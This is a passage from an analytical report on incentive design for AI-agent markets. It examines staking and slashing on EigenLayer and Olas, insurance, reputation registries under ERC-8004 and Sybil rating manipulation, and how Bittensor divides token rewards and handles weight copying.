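Depositors can easily look up the 5%, but the 2% is close to guesswork for AI agents because there is almost no record of past slashes. On EigenLayer, returns have also come partly from reward tokens issued by the project. EigenLayer's *Incentives Committee Update #1* restricted these rewards from 19 March 2026 to deposits that support productive services. This subsidy attracts deposits, but it isn't based on any particular operator's risk.

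A pool also weakens deterrence by creating moral hazard, as insurance does. If outsiders post the whole 800 dollars, the firm gains 200 dollars by selling the list and loses nothing from the stake. If the firm contributes 80 dollars and q is 0.25, its expected loss is 20 dollars. Only what the firm itself stands to lose counts towards deterrence, so its own deposit would still have to exceed 800 dollars, however large the pool. The prospect of losing future business could replace some of that deposit if the pool can permanently exclude a dishonest firm. Otherwise the depositors have to monitor the firm, and stakes were attractive partly because they might save people that work.

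Pools also face adverse selection. Suppose half the firms have a 1% yearly chance of losing an 800-dollar stake and the other half have a 9% chance. The fair yearly charges are 8 and 72 dollars, but a pool that can't tell the firms apart has to charge everyone the average of 40. A careful firm with savings will post its own stake instead. Once the careful firms have left, 40 dollars no longer covers the expected losses, and the pool has to charge 72.

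Depositors in a large pool share one another's losses, and many of those losses may occur at once. Twenty firms whose agents use the same model could all leak data through the same flaw in one week. Ethereum penalizes validators more heavily when many are slashed within a short time, because this may indicate a coordinated attack. The same rule would be harsh on AI agents, because a faulty model update could make many of them fail at once without any coordination.

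A guarantee also shrinks when depositors leave. ether.fi was the largest business built on EigenLayer's restaking, with about half its assets there in early 2026. The Defiant's *ether.fi Removes Restaking From weETH, Nearing A Full EigenLayer Exit* (2026) reports that the share had fallen below 1% by August. Total deposits in EigenCloud had fallen to 5.10 billion dollars from a peak of 22.06 billion a year earlier, partly because the price of ether fell. Anyone who relies on a pool should therefore check how much of it belongs to a few large depositors.

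Some pools carry risks unrelated to the conduct of the operators they guarantee. ether.fi now directs customers who want restaking to the weETHs token, which uses the rival system Symbiotic. Part of the token's collateral supports a loan to a credit firm. The firm puts the borrowed money into a vault that funds a broker. If the broker fails, depositors could lose money without any slashing, which would leave less to pay for misconduct.

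### Which rules are in force

Slashing has been live on EigenLayer's main network since 17 April 2025, but it is optional for services, operators and depositors. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* reported that mev-commit, a service already connected to EigenLayer, would not turn slashing on at that stage. Eigen Labs, the company that develops EigenLayer, has since named ETHGas, DIN, LayerZero and Cap as services whose stakes can be slashed or redistributed. These four services deal in blockchain infrastructure and credit, not in work by AI agents.

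One large slash on EigenLayer involved no alleged misconduct. A depositor reports in a forum post, *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026* (2026), that the operator EigenYields set up its own service and used it to slash the deposits people had delegated to EigenYields. According to the post, the money went to vaults that EigenYields described as a strategy for earning a return. The public slashing history lists the amount as about 250 million, without a unit. The depositor had held tokens worth $3,570 and got practically nothing back on withdrawal.

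EigenYields replied that it had announced the move on 13 April and that depositors could withdraw from its vaults on 12 May. That would put the announcement two weeks after the slash. Even by the operator's account, slashing, which is meant to punish broken promises, had moved the savings of people who hadn't broken any. The thread ends before 12 May, so it doesn't show whether anyone lost money permanently.

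Redistribution made this possible. EigenCloud's documentation states that there is in general "an incentive to slash user funds" once a service can redistribute them, and it lists collusion between operators and services among the risks. An earlier forum post, *Risks of an in-protocol redistribution design*, warned that the feature would make operators and services more attractive targets for thieves.

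EigenLayer has since added a seven-day delay before slashed money can leave the system, during which a group of key holders can block the transfer. Previously, according to *[DRAFT] ELIP-016*, a service could slash a deposit and move the money out in the same instant, and some operators had stopped working but still held people's delegations. *Protocol Council Evaluation* (mcurtis, 2026) records the new rule's approval on 15 June. One commenter on the draft observed that depositors get no notice when their operator is slashed, so the delay mainly helps those who are already watching.

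Operators on Olas, formerly called Autonolas, post bonds for AI agents. According to Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service*, the agent's owner opens registration, and operators register running copies of the agent, called instances. Once operators have filled every place, the owner deploys the agent with a shared account. To end the arrangement, the owner terminates the agent and then releases the bonds. Operators cannot register an instance's address with another agent until the owner releases the bonds.

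None of these stages involves an accusation or a ruling. Olas may have slashing rules elsewhere in its contracts, which Immunefi lists on Ethereum and seven other blockchains, but a rule deters operators only if they expect someone to enforce it. There seems to be no public case, on Olas, EigenLayer or any other system, of backers losing a stake because an AI agent they backed misbehaved, though a small case could easily have gone unnoticed. The value of q in a working market for AI agents is still unknown, and so is the stake that would deter cheating there.

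### Wrongful slashing and appeals

An honest firm can lose its stake through a mistaken ruling, a software fault or a false accusation. Call the probability of this f for each job. Cheating then raises the firm's chance of losing the stake from f to q, and the condition becomes

S > g/(q − f).

If f is 1%, the stake has to exceed 833 dollars. The larger problem is that an honest firm can then expect to lose 8.33 dollars of its 10-dollar fee on each job to wrongful slashing. At 5%, the stake rises to 1,000 dollars and the expected loss to 50 dollars, five times the fee. Even the 1% rate would drive most honest firms out of this market, which seems to me the most serious objection to protecting small jobs with large stakes.

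The choice of who receives the money affects both kinds of error. If the shop receives the 800 dollars, a false accusation is worth far more to it than the cleaned list. If the contract burns the money, the shop has no financial reason to make even a true accusation, and q falls. A bond from the accuser reduces the temptation to lie. If false accusations succeed 10% of the time, they stop being profitable once the bond exceeds

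800 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 89 dollars.

An honest shop would have to risk the same 89 dollars over a 10-dollar job. The contract could instead pay the shop only for losses it can document and burn the rest. The shop would then have less to gain from framing the firm, but someone would have to check the losses.

A veto over slashing gives an accused operator a second chance. EigenLayer originally had a veto committee for the whole system, but CoinLab reports that the committee is gone and that nobody reviews the penalty rules each service writes. Symbiotic's code includes a separate contract, VetoSlasher, that lets a designated party block a slash (ChainSecurity, *Symbiotic Core Audit*). A veto holder can also protect a guilty operator, so an attacker may find it cheaper to bribe the holder than the evaluators. An appeal to a person would also cost more than the job.

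Depositors also have to watch for rule changes. A service on EigenLayer has to wait 17.5 days before it can replace its slashing contract. In a summary of reviewers' comments for EigenLayer's Protocol Council, matt.nelson (2026) reports one reviewer's point that a service with an upgradeable contract can avoid the wait by rewriting the rules without replacing the contract. Another reviewer doubted that a delay protects people who cannot tell what has changed.

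### Insurance instead of a stake

A stake is meant both to deter the firm and to compensate the shop, and insurance separates these two purposes. If a leak would cost the shop 5,000 dollars and happens in one job out of 10,000, the expected loss is 50 cents per job. An insurer could cover each job for somewhat more than that without locking up 5,000 dollars every time, because few customers will claim in the same month. If the shop buys the policy itself, it may only have to prove that the leak happened, not who was responsible.

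The insurer then faces the same problems as a staking pool. It has to estimate the risk with little history, and a flaw shared by many agents could trigger all the claims at once. An insured firm may also take less care. Blockdaemon offers its customers a guarantee against slashing losses, which makes sense for depositors who have no control over the operator. A similar policy for the firm that handles the list would remove the reason for its stake.

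A deposit and insurance can work together if the firm's deposit pays first and the insurer covers the rest. Investment pools already use such "first-loss" money. After an incident at another project in 2026, a vault called EarnETH used 143.98 ether of it to absorb costs, according to the *Kelp Incident Review*. That was not a slash, but the same order of payment would suit the customer list. A deposit of just over 800 dollars gives the firm a reason not to sell the file, and the insurer pays the remaining 4,200 if it leaks anyway. An insurer would probably want to know who owns the firm before selling such a policy, whereas a smart contract can hold a stake without anyone knowing who the owner is.

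## Reputation when identities can be replaced

A customer on an open agent market usually can't find out who owns the data-cleaning firm. The firm may still behave well if its record brings in work and cheating would ruin that record. A record ties up no money, unlike an 800-dollar stake, and customers can avoid a firm they merely suspect, without proving anything to an evaluator. But the firm has little to lose by cheating if it can abandon its account and start again under a new one, which is called an identity reset. On a blockchain, a reset takes little more than a new key pair.

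### The three ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for finding and judging unfamiliar agents, went live on the main network on 29 January 2026. It defines three public registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where other software can reach it. The firm's entry would show which blockchain account controls its agent, but not who owns the account, whether the agent can clean a list, or whether the firm has 50 other entries. Sun and colleagues note that registration alone does not limit the influence a party gains through Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts it secretly controls. Owners can also transfer the token, so a thief could buy the firm's entry along with its good record.

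In the reputation registry, a reviewer posts a number and up to two tags, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with proof of payment. In Ethereum's first draft, a provider had to authorise each customer's feedback when it accepted the job. The contracts now in use accept ratings from any account except the agent's owner and operators, so a rating doesn't prove that the reviewer hired the agent.

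The validation registry is for independent checks. In Ethereum's later text, the agent's owner names a validator, which examines the work and returns a number from 0 to 100. The entry records that number but doesn't prove that the validator was careful or independent of the owner. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves this registry out because it has hardly been used.

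Registration counts are a poor measure of how many agents are at work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 identities on 26 networks. BNB Smart Chain has 62% of these identities but 2% of the feedback, while Base has about 11% of the identities and 79% of the feedback.

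### What cheap pseudonyms cost newcomers

Online forums and auction sites had the problem of replaceable identities long before AI agents did. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses it with a simple game. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up an account's history, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new account.

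If players have to keep their accounts, they can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. If new accounts are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra point and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

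A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Suppose 10% of a large population leaves after each round. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, veterans then need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. A newcomer expects −0.05 points in its first round, while a veteran expects 1.06. A cheat who restarts therefore gives up 1.11 points if it is still playing in the next round, which has a probability of 90%. The expected loss is

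0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 point,

which cancels the gain from cheating.

These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Veterans gain less than newcomers lose, so the average player is about half a point worse off over a lifetime of ten rounds. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Veterans have to be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or everyone would cheat and restart under new identities. Transferring value from newcomers to veterans creates that gap with the least waste. Giving newcomers only small jobs at first wastes more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

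Newcomers' dues can take many forms. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices. People who traded *Magic* cards online expected the trader without a reputation to send cards first.

Suppose again that the data-cleaning firm can sell a stolen list for 200 dollars and has a 25% chance of being found out and having to restart. To deter theft, the dues for restarting must be more than 800 dollars, the same as the minimum stake. A new firm could pay them by cleaning 80 lists for free. An honest firm gets its stake back when it leaves the market, but it can recover its dues only by charging more later.

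### Honest work or a fresh start

Gatta and colleagues ask when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep a provider honest. Their model describes a reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its depth (how much recent evidence supports them), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Together they determine the provider's business volume, the value that customers entrust to it in each period. In the numerical examples, volume is the square root of the product of level and depth. A provider with a level of 0.9 has a volume of 0.3 if its depth is 0.1, and 0.9 if its depth is 0.9.

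The fee, the amount a cheat can steal and the stake are all shares of that volume.

| Symbol | Meaning | Symbol in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| v | Business volume per period | v |
| f | Fee for honest work | f |
| s | Share of the volume that a cheat can steal | θ |
| k | Stake, as a share of the volume | κ with superscript S |
| a | Cost of locking up one dollar of stake for one period | a |
| b | Discount factor: today's value of one dollar earned next period | β |
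| r | Fixed cost of restarting | κ with superscript R |

In each period, the provider can work honestly or take the money. Honest work earns the fee, less the cost of the locked-up stake and of whatever effort the provider makes:

(f − ak)v − effort.

Good work also improves the provider's ratings, which brings in more business later. If the provider cheats instead, it takes what it can steal, loses its stake and pays to restart:

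(s − k)v − r.

It then begins the next period with almost no reputation. The provider chooses whichever of the two options is worth more, counting everything it expects to earn afterwards.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a cheat that keeps its old account. Its ratings fall, but its long record preserves part of its reputation. If the value of future business is otherwise the same, this makes cheating more attractive than if it had to start from nothing. Their simulations generally support this. A market therefore gains from making a cheat's old account worthless, provided that a new account is also worth little.

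### When a better reputation increases temptation

A provider with a good reputation has more to lose by stealing, but it can also steal more because customers entrust more to it. Which effect is stronger depends on the fee, the share it can steal, and how much it values future income.

Suppose first that reputations hardly change from one period to the next. Extra effort then brings no reward, so the provider doesn't make any. Honest work earns (f − ak)v in every period, which is worth (f − ak)v/(1 − b) in total. Cheating brings in (s − k)v once, plus or minus amounts that don't depend on the current volume. Subtracting the value of honest work from the value of cheating and multiplying by (1 − b) gives the coefficient of v:

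(s − k)(1 − b) − f + ak.

If this number is positive, temptation rises with reputation. If it is negative, a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest.

Take s = 0.7, f = 0.06, b = 0.9 and a = 0.03. Without a stake, the test gives

0.7 × 0.1 − 0.06 = +0.010.

An extra dollar of business brings in 6 cents in every period, worth 60 cents in total, but a cheat could steal 70 cents of it. With a stake of 20% of the volume, the result is

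0.5 × 0.1 − 0.06 + 0.03 × 0.2 = −0.004,

so reputation begins to discipline the provider.

The sign shows only how the temptation to cheat changes with reputation. Whether cheating pays also depends on the cost of restarting. Suppose the largest possible volume is 1,000 dollars per period. With Gatta and colleagues' other values, restarting costs 50 dollars and a new account begins with 10 dollars of business per period. The table gives the total dollar value of each choice for a small provider and the largest one.

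| Stake | Sign test | Honest, volume 300 | Cheat, volume 300 | Honest, volume 1,000 | Cheat, volume 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.010 | 180 | 165 | 600 | 655 |
| 10% | +0.003 | 171 | 135 | 570 | 555 |
| 20% | −0.004 | 162 | 105 | 540 | 455 |

Without a stake, the small provider stays honest and the large one cheats, with the switch at a volume of about 446 dollars. With a 10% stake, the temptation to cheat still rises with volume, but even the largest provider does better by staying honest. With a 20% stake, the advantage of honesty grows with volume. These values are illustrative and don't come from a real market.

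The sign test holds for reputations that change slowly. When Gatta and colleagues gave new information a weight of 0.1% per period, their full simulation almost matched the simple formula. The match worsened as they raised the weight to 1%, 10% and 20%, and in some cases temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. Rated agents on Base average only 4.3 feedback records each. In a plain average, the fifth rating has a weight of 20%, so the test may be unreliable for most of these agents.

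### How much stake a reputation can replace

In the same example, a stake of about 8% of the volume is enough to keep providers of every size honest. But suppose that a cheat could pay the 50 dollars and recover all its business at once. It would then need to compare only the current period's gains, and the stake needed for the largest provider would be

(0.7 − 0.06 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.03) ≈ 61%.

A lasting reputation replaces part of the stake, equal to the difference between 8% and 61%. Most of this benefit disappears if agents can easily reset their identities.

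Both percentages assume that a cheat always loses its stake. This matters a great deal, because an honest provider bears the cost of the stake in every period. If a cheat loses the stake only a quarter of the time, the test for a 20% stake becomes

(0.7 − 0.25 × 0.2) × 0.1 − 0.06 + 0.03 × 0.2 = +0.011,

slightly worse than with no stake at all. Cheating now pays from a volume of about 410 dollars instead of 446, even though the cheat still loses its reputation every time. A stake that nobody is likely to enforce can therefore do more to discourage honest work than to discourage cheating.

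### Expensive stakes and careless work

A stake can also work against its purpose when slashing is certain, if locking up money costs enough. For each dollar staked, a cheat loses one dollar, while an honest provider pays a dollars per period, or a/(1 − b) dollars in total. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.9, that total is 30 cents, less than the cheat would lose. With a = 0.075 and b = 0.95, it is 1.50 dollars, and a larger stake then weakens the discipline that reputation provides. With those same values, a fee of 10% and a stealable share of 99%, raising the stake from zero to 20% moves the sign test from −0.051 to −0.046.

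Gatta and colleagues show that providers with enough business can be more tempted to cheat in such a case, but that none switches from honesty to cheating as a result. Their proof covers only the limiting case in which honest work leaves a reputation unchanged, and it requires a < f, so that honest work remains profitable. If locking up the stake cost more than the fee, honest providers would lose money on every job, and a larger stake might well cause more cheating. They leave that case for later work.

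Staking can cost the provider less if the stake earns interest. Gatta and colleagues also suggest staking assets with few other uses. This lowers the cost too, but the provider may also be less concerned about losing a token that is hard to sell.

Larger stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. With a 20% stake, the provider keeps 5.4 cents of each extra dollar of business instead of 6, so it has less reason to work hard for a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a provider that always stays honest, the best level of effort never rises with the stake and may fall, though they don't say by how much in practice. Effort also tends to fall as the provider's rating improves, because it has less to gain, and to rise with the depth of its record, because a good rating attracts more business when a long record supports it. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a protocol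 should require no more stake than is needed to prevent cheating.

### What the feedback records contain

The model rests on the assumptions that good work earns good ratings and that good ratings bring in business. ERC-8004's records give little support for either. Xiong and colleagues report that by May 2026, only 1,559 of the 32,343 agents registered on Ethereum (about 5%) had received any feedback.

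They also looked for links between the feedback on all three blockchains and actual tasks or payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
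| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A reviewer may have hired an agent without attaching the evidence, so the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent USDC to anyone by the kind of signed transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet or by another method, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

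To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. A common source doesn't prove common control, since unrelated customers of one exchange could share one. Stronger evidence is that the largest groups worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and tags, which looks more like a program than like independent customers. On Ethereum, feedback from the flagged groups raised the typical affected agent's score by 11 points, counting only agents that also had other feedback. On BNB Smart Chain, it lowered scores by 9 points.

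Even honest scores are hard to compare. The registry sets no fixed scale for its numbers, so some reviewers post ratings out of 100, others post 0 or 1, and some post an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, the tag "review" covers ratings out of 5 as well as out of 100, so a score of 4 could be very good or terrible.

### The price of a good score

A single rating can move a plain average to any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that moves its average to t is

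(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, and the contract would accept it.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The number of top ratings needed to raise the average to t is then

n(t − m)/(100 − t),

rounded up. An agent with five ratings that average 80 needs five more to reach 90. On each blockchain, the median agent with ratings of this kind needed just one. That costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received 70 cents in x402 payments that the researchers could attribute to it.

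The owner of an agent can't rate it from the account that controls it, but can from a new wallet. A cheat who restarts on Base could buy 100 top ratings for about 27 cents, plus the cost of setting up the wallets. If customers trust public averages, the new account has a high score and what looks like a substantial record from its first day, and the market is close to the case that required a 61% stake. If customers ignore the averages, a cheat loses nothing when its score is ruined. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether manipulated scores have caused anyone to lose money.

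Ethereum's standard warns that Sybil identities can inflate reputations. Anyone who calls the registry's function for averaging scores must choose which reviewers to count, and the standard leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of services did not yet exist, although one service, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base.

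### Limiting what extra accounts can do

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, because an attacker then needs about half of all ratings to control the score. That would protect an agent with 1,000 honest ratings, but an attacker could still control the median for an agent with four honest ratings for one or two cents on Base.

They also recommend linking each rating to a payment or a completed task. This would stop strangers from rating agents they have never paid. It would be less effective against an owner who pays its own agent from a second wallet, since the owner gets the money back and loses only the transaction fee. Another proposal limits the combined influence of reviewers with the same source of funds, but an attacker could use several sources.

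Influence can instead depend on a resource that users can't increase by opening new accounts. Kleros, a system that settles disputes with paid jurors, selects them in proportion to their stakes. According to Sun and colleagues, dividing a stake among many accounts therefore doesn't increase its total weight. However, wealthy participants have more influence, whether or not they are honest.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network in which agents give one another limited amounts of trust. Suppose honest agents together extend 50 dollars of trust to the firm and its associates. If the firm creates a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, the whole group still has only 50 dollars of trust from honest agents. An honest newcomer has to wait until someone inside the network trusts it, which is another form of dues.

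An entry fee for each account makes the dues explicit. It also avoids the need for someone to judge when a provider should forfeit a stake. Friedman and Resnick object that the same fee burdens some people more than others. An 800-dollar fee could keep out a small honest firm, but a thief who expects to sell 20 lists for 4,000 dollars would pay it.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who someone is and issues that person only one identifier for each market. People can still use ordinary accounts, but others have reason to distrust anyone who does. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify an identifier without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature copies onto the identifier inside, so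 the applicant can later prove that it is genuine.

In an agent market, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because anyone can make another copy of an agent. The intermediary would also need a reliable way to tie each application to one person or company, or a firm could apply again through a relative or a shell company. One mistake need not permanently ruin an honest firm that can't replace its identifier. In Friedman and Resnick's game with permanent accounts, the other players refuse to cooperate with an offender for only one round, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

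## Paying and governing agents with project tokens

A lasting reputation makes the data-cleaning firm's future income depend on its own conduct. A project can also make that income depend on the project's success by paying the firm in a token the project issues. The token gains value if the project attracts users and may become worthless if it doesn't.

### Why a project issues its own token

A stablecoin is the simpler way to pay for a job, since its price stays steady. But a new market has no customers to pay its first providers, so it can create tokens to pay them. It can also sell tokens to investors. Fortune (2024) reported that venture capital firms had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of TAO, the token of the AI network Bittensor.

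Projects also use tokens to ration a scarce service, to give more influence to people who lock up more tokens, and to count votes. Some projects want to use one token for several of these purposes. For example, in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes a token for staking, slashing and coordination in a planned economy of AI agents. Ruan works for the foundation behind the project.

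A project could take deposits and access fees in USDC. It needs its own token only if it wants to pay rewards before it has any money. This may be why sceptics see most of these tokens as speculation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study in which Mafrur concluded that AI tokens are mainly used for speculation, while most of the computing happens outside the blockchain.

The price of a token that pays for work on a network depends on demand for the whole network, which may have thousands of providers. People buy a token tied to a single AI agent as a bet on that agent's success, but the token may lack the right to earnings that a company share might carry.

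### How Bittensor pays for work

Jacob Steeves founded Bittensor in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counts 128 active "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or images. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each subnet has its own token, called alpha, which people buy with TAO.

If a subnet cleaned customer lists, the data-cleaning firm would be a miner there and earn that subnet's alpha. To pay its staff, it would have to sell the alpha for TAO, then the TAO for dollars.

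A validator's influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens others delegate to it. By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake may score others. A validator's stake works differently from the firm's 800-dollar deposit because, under Bittensor's rules for dividing rewards, a validator whose scores differ from the majority's earns less but keeps its stake.

Bittensor's *Emissions* illustrates the scoring with three validators and three miners:

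| | Stake | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator 2 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' reward | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

The ceiling is the highest score that validators with about half of the stake support. Only validator 1, with 40% of the stake, gave miner A more than 0.20, so the software cuts its 0.60 to 0.20. It then multiplies the remaining scores by stake and adds them up. For miner A, this gives

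40 × 0.20 + 35 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10 = 17.5.

Miner B gets 27.5 and miner C gets 22, and dividing each figure by the total of 67 gives the last row. Without the ceiling, miner A would have received 33.5% of the reward. The ceiling therefore limits how much validators with a minority of the stake can raise a favoured miner's reward. But a validator with more than half of the stake would set every ceiling at its own scores.

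Validators earn more for agreeing with the majority. If the scores in the example stay the same, the default formula eventually pays each validator in proportion to its stake times the sum of its scores after the cuts. That sum is 0.80 for validator 2 and 0.60 for the other two, so validator 2 earns a third more per token staked. Validator 1 may have been right that miner A did the best work, but the formula can't account for that.

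By default, miners receive 41% of a Bittensor subnet's new alpha tokens, validators and their backers 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change this split, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. They can take up to 33% but must leave at least 33% for miners.

### Dividing new tokens among subnets

Bittensor creates about 3,600 TAO a day, worth roughly 550,000 dollars at the early December price of about 153 dollars reported in EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages*. The rules for dividing new TAO among the subnets have changed several times. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the original system, Maymin describes the changes of 2025, and the July 2026 text of Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the date of the return to price-based shares.

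| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | The 64 largest validators set each subnet's share |
| February 2025 | Shares follow the price of each subnet's alpha |
| November 2025 | Shares follow the net flow of TAO into each subnet |
| December 2025 | The total amount of new TAO halves |
| June 2026 | Shares follow prices again, with a reduction where miners' rewards go to the subnet's owner |
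| July 2026 | Subnets with weak demand lose most of their share |

The July rule multiplies each subnet's share x by

1 / [1 + (m/x)³],

where m is normally the 32nd-highest share. The remaining amounts are then scaled up so that they add to the total. A subnet at m keeps half of its original weight, one at twice m keeps 89%, and one at half of m keeps 11%.

Since February 2025, these rules have mainly rewarded subnets whose tokens people want to buy. That would direct money to useful work if buyers judged the work carefully. But Maymin points out that subnets that attract more capital receive more new tokens, which can attract still more capital. Prices are also easy to move in small subnets. In the basic trading pool that Maymin analyses, adding 1% more TAO raises the price of alpha by about 2%. Bittensor now uses a slow-moving average of prices, which makes it harder to gain rewards from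 a brief burst of buying.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun measured concentration in all 64 subnets that were active up to 12 February 2025, using about 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

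They also compared rewards with stake and with Bittensor's own measures of performance:

| | Correlation of reward with stake | Correlation of reward with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that rewards depend too much on wealth and too little on quality. The formula pays validators in proportion to stake, so the validator figures are partly by design. It doesn't use a miner's own stake, but successful miners may have larger stakes because they leave their earnings staked. The performance measures record agreement among validators, so they aren't independent evidence of who did good work. The data end the day before subnet tokens were introduced. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project.

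As a remedy, they tested a cap on stakes at the 88th percentile. In their calculations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets, so enforcing it would require some way to identify wallets with the same owner.

### Earning rewards without useful work

Reward farming means collecting tokens for activity that satisfies the formula but helps nobody. The best-documented form on Bittensor is copying other validators' scores. In the example, a fourth validator with a small stake could submit scores in proportion to the three ceilings and earn as much per token as validator 2 without opening any customer lists.

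Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that many large copiers used to earn more per token than any honest validator. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, copying also gives new validators the good returns they need to attract delegated stake. If most validators copy, a subnet may have dozens of recorded opinions but only a few independent ones, much like the committees of similar evaluators discussed earlier.

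Bittensor's main defence against copying is to encrypt scores and reveal them later, so that copiers see only old scores. In *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), the organisation Opentensor simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on each of 30 subnets. On 20 of them, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return per token below the median validator's. Copying was still more profitable than backing another validator, which would take a commission, 18% by default, from the copier's earnings. Switching would make sense only if the copier's return fell to 82% of the median or less, which did not happen on any of the 30 subnets.

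That simulation predates several changes to the system. In August 2025, the staking company TrustedStake called the remaining difference in returns between copiers and other validators "negligible", according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. TrustedStake sells access to validators it describes as honest, so it has an interest in that claim. If copiers earn as much as honest validators, validators also have no financial reason to do the work themselves.

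Delays help only if miners' performance changes quickly. If the same three firms clean lists best for months, last week's scores are good enough to copy. Like Bittensor, the network described in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) pays validators for scores close to the stake-weighted consensus, so they also have an incentive to agree.

Subnet owners can also farm rewards by directing miners' rewards to their own accounts, which is why the June 2026 rule reduces a subnet's share when this happens. It covers accounts identified on the chain as the owner's, so an owner who mines under an unrelated account may escape it.

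### Who changes the rules

Token voting usually gives each token one vote, so people who hold more tokens have more say over the rules. Bittensor's token holders currently have no such vote. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Opentensor Foundation controlled upgrades and other protocol changes through three keys as of mid-2026.

Bittensor's planned system would let two of the three key holders advance a proposal. The proposal would then take effect automatically unless a group of at most 32 large validators and subnet owners cancelled it with 51% of their votes. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* warns that this second stage adds no check until the group's seats are filled. Ordinary token holders would influence the outcome only indirectly, through the validators and subnets they back.

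This concentration of control became a public dispute in April 2026, when the developer Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that Covenant AI's founder accused Steeves of never giving up control and of using large token sales to pressure the company. Steeves responded that the disputed changes would produce subnets that run without a leader, according to Particle.news' *Covenant AI Quits Bittensor Over Centralization Claims as TAO Falls*. The documentation doesn't settle what happened, but it confirms that very few people can change the network.

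### Tokens tied to one agent

Virtuals Protocol, whose escrow system was described earlier, also lets people issue a token for an individual AI agent. A contract sells the token at a price that rises as more people buy. These tokens trade through Virtuals' own token, VIRTUAL, so demand for any of them also creates demand for VIRTUAL. *Toward Web 4.0* found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of the market value of 13 agent projects with tokens.

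*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and had lost between 88% and 99% of their market value by mid-year. On 30 November 2025, AIXBT, a Virtuals agent that publishes investment advice, still had 421,080 token holders but managed only $3,393. Axelrod, a trading agent on the same platform, had 28,189 holders.

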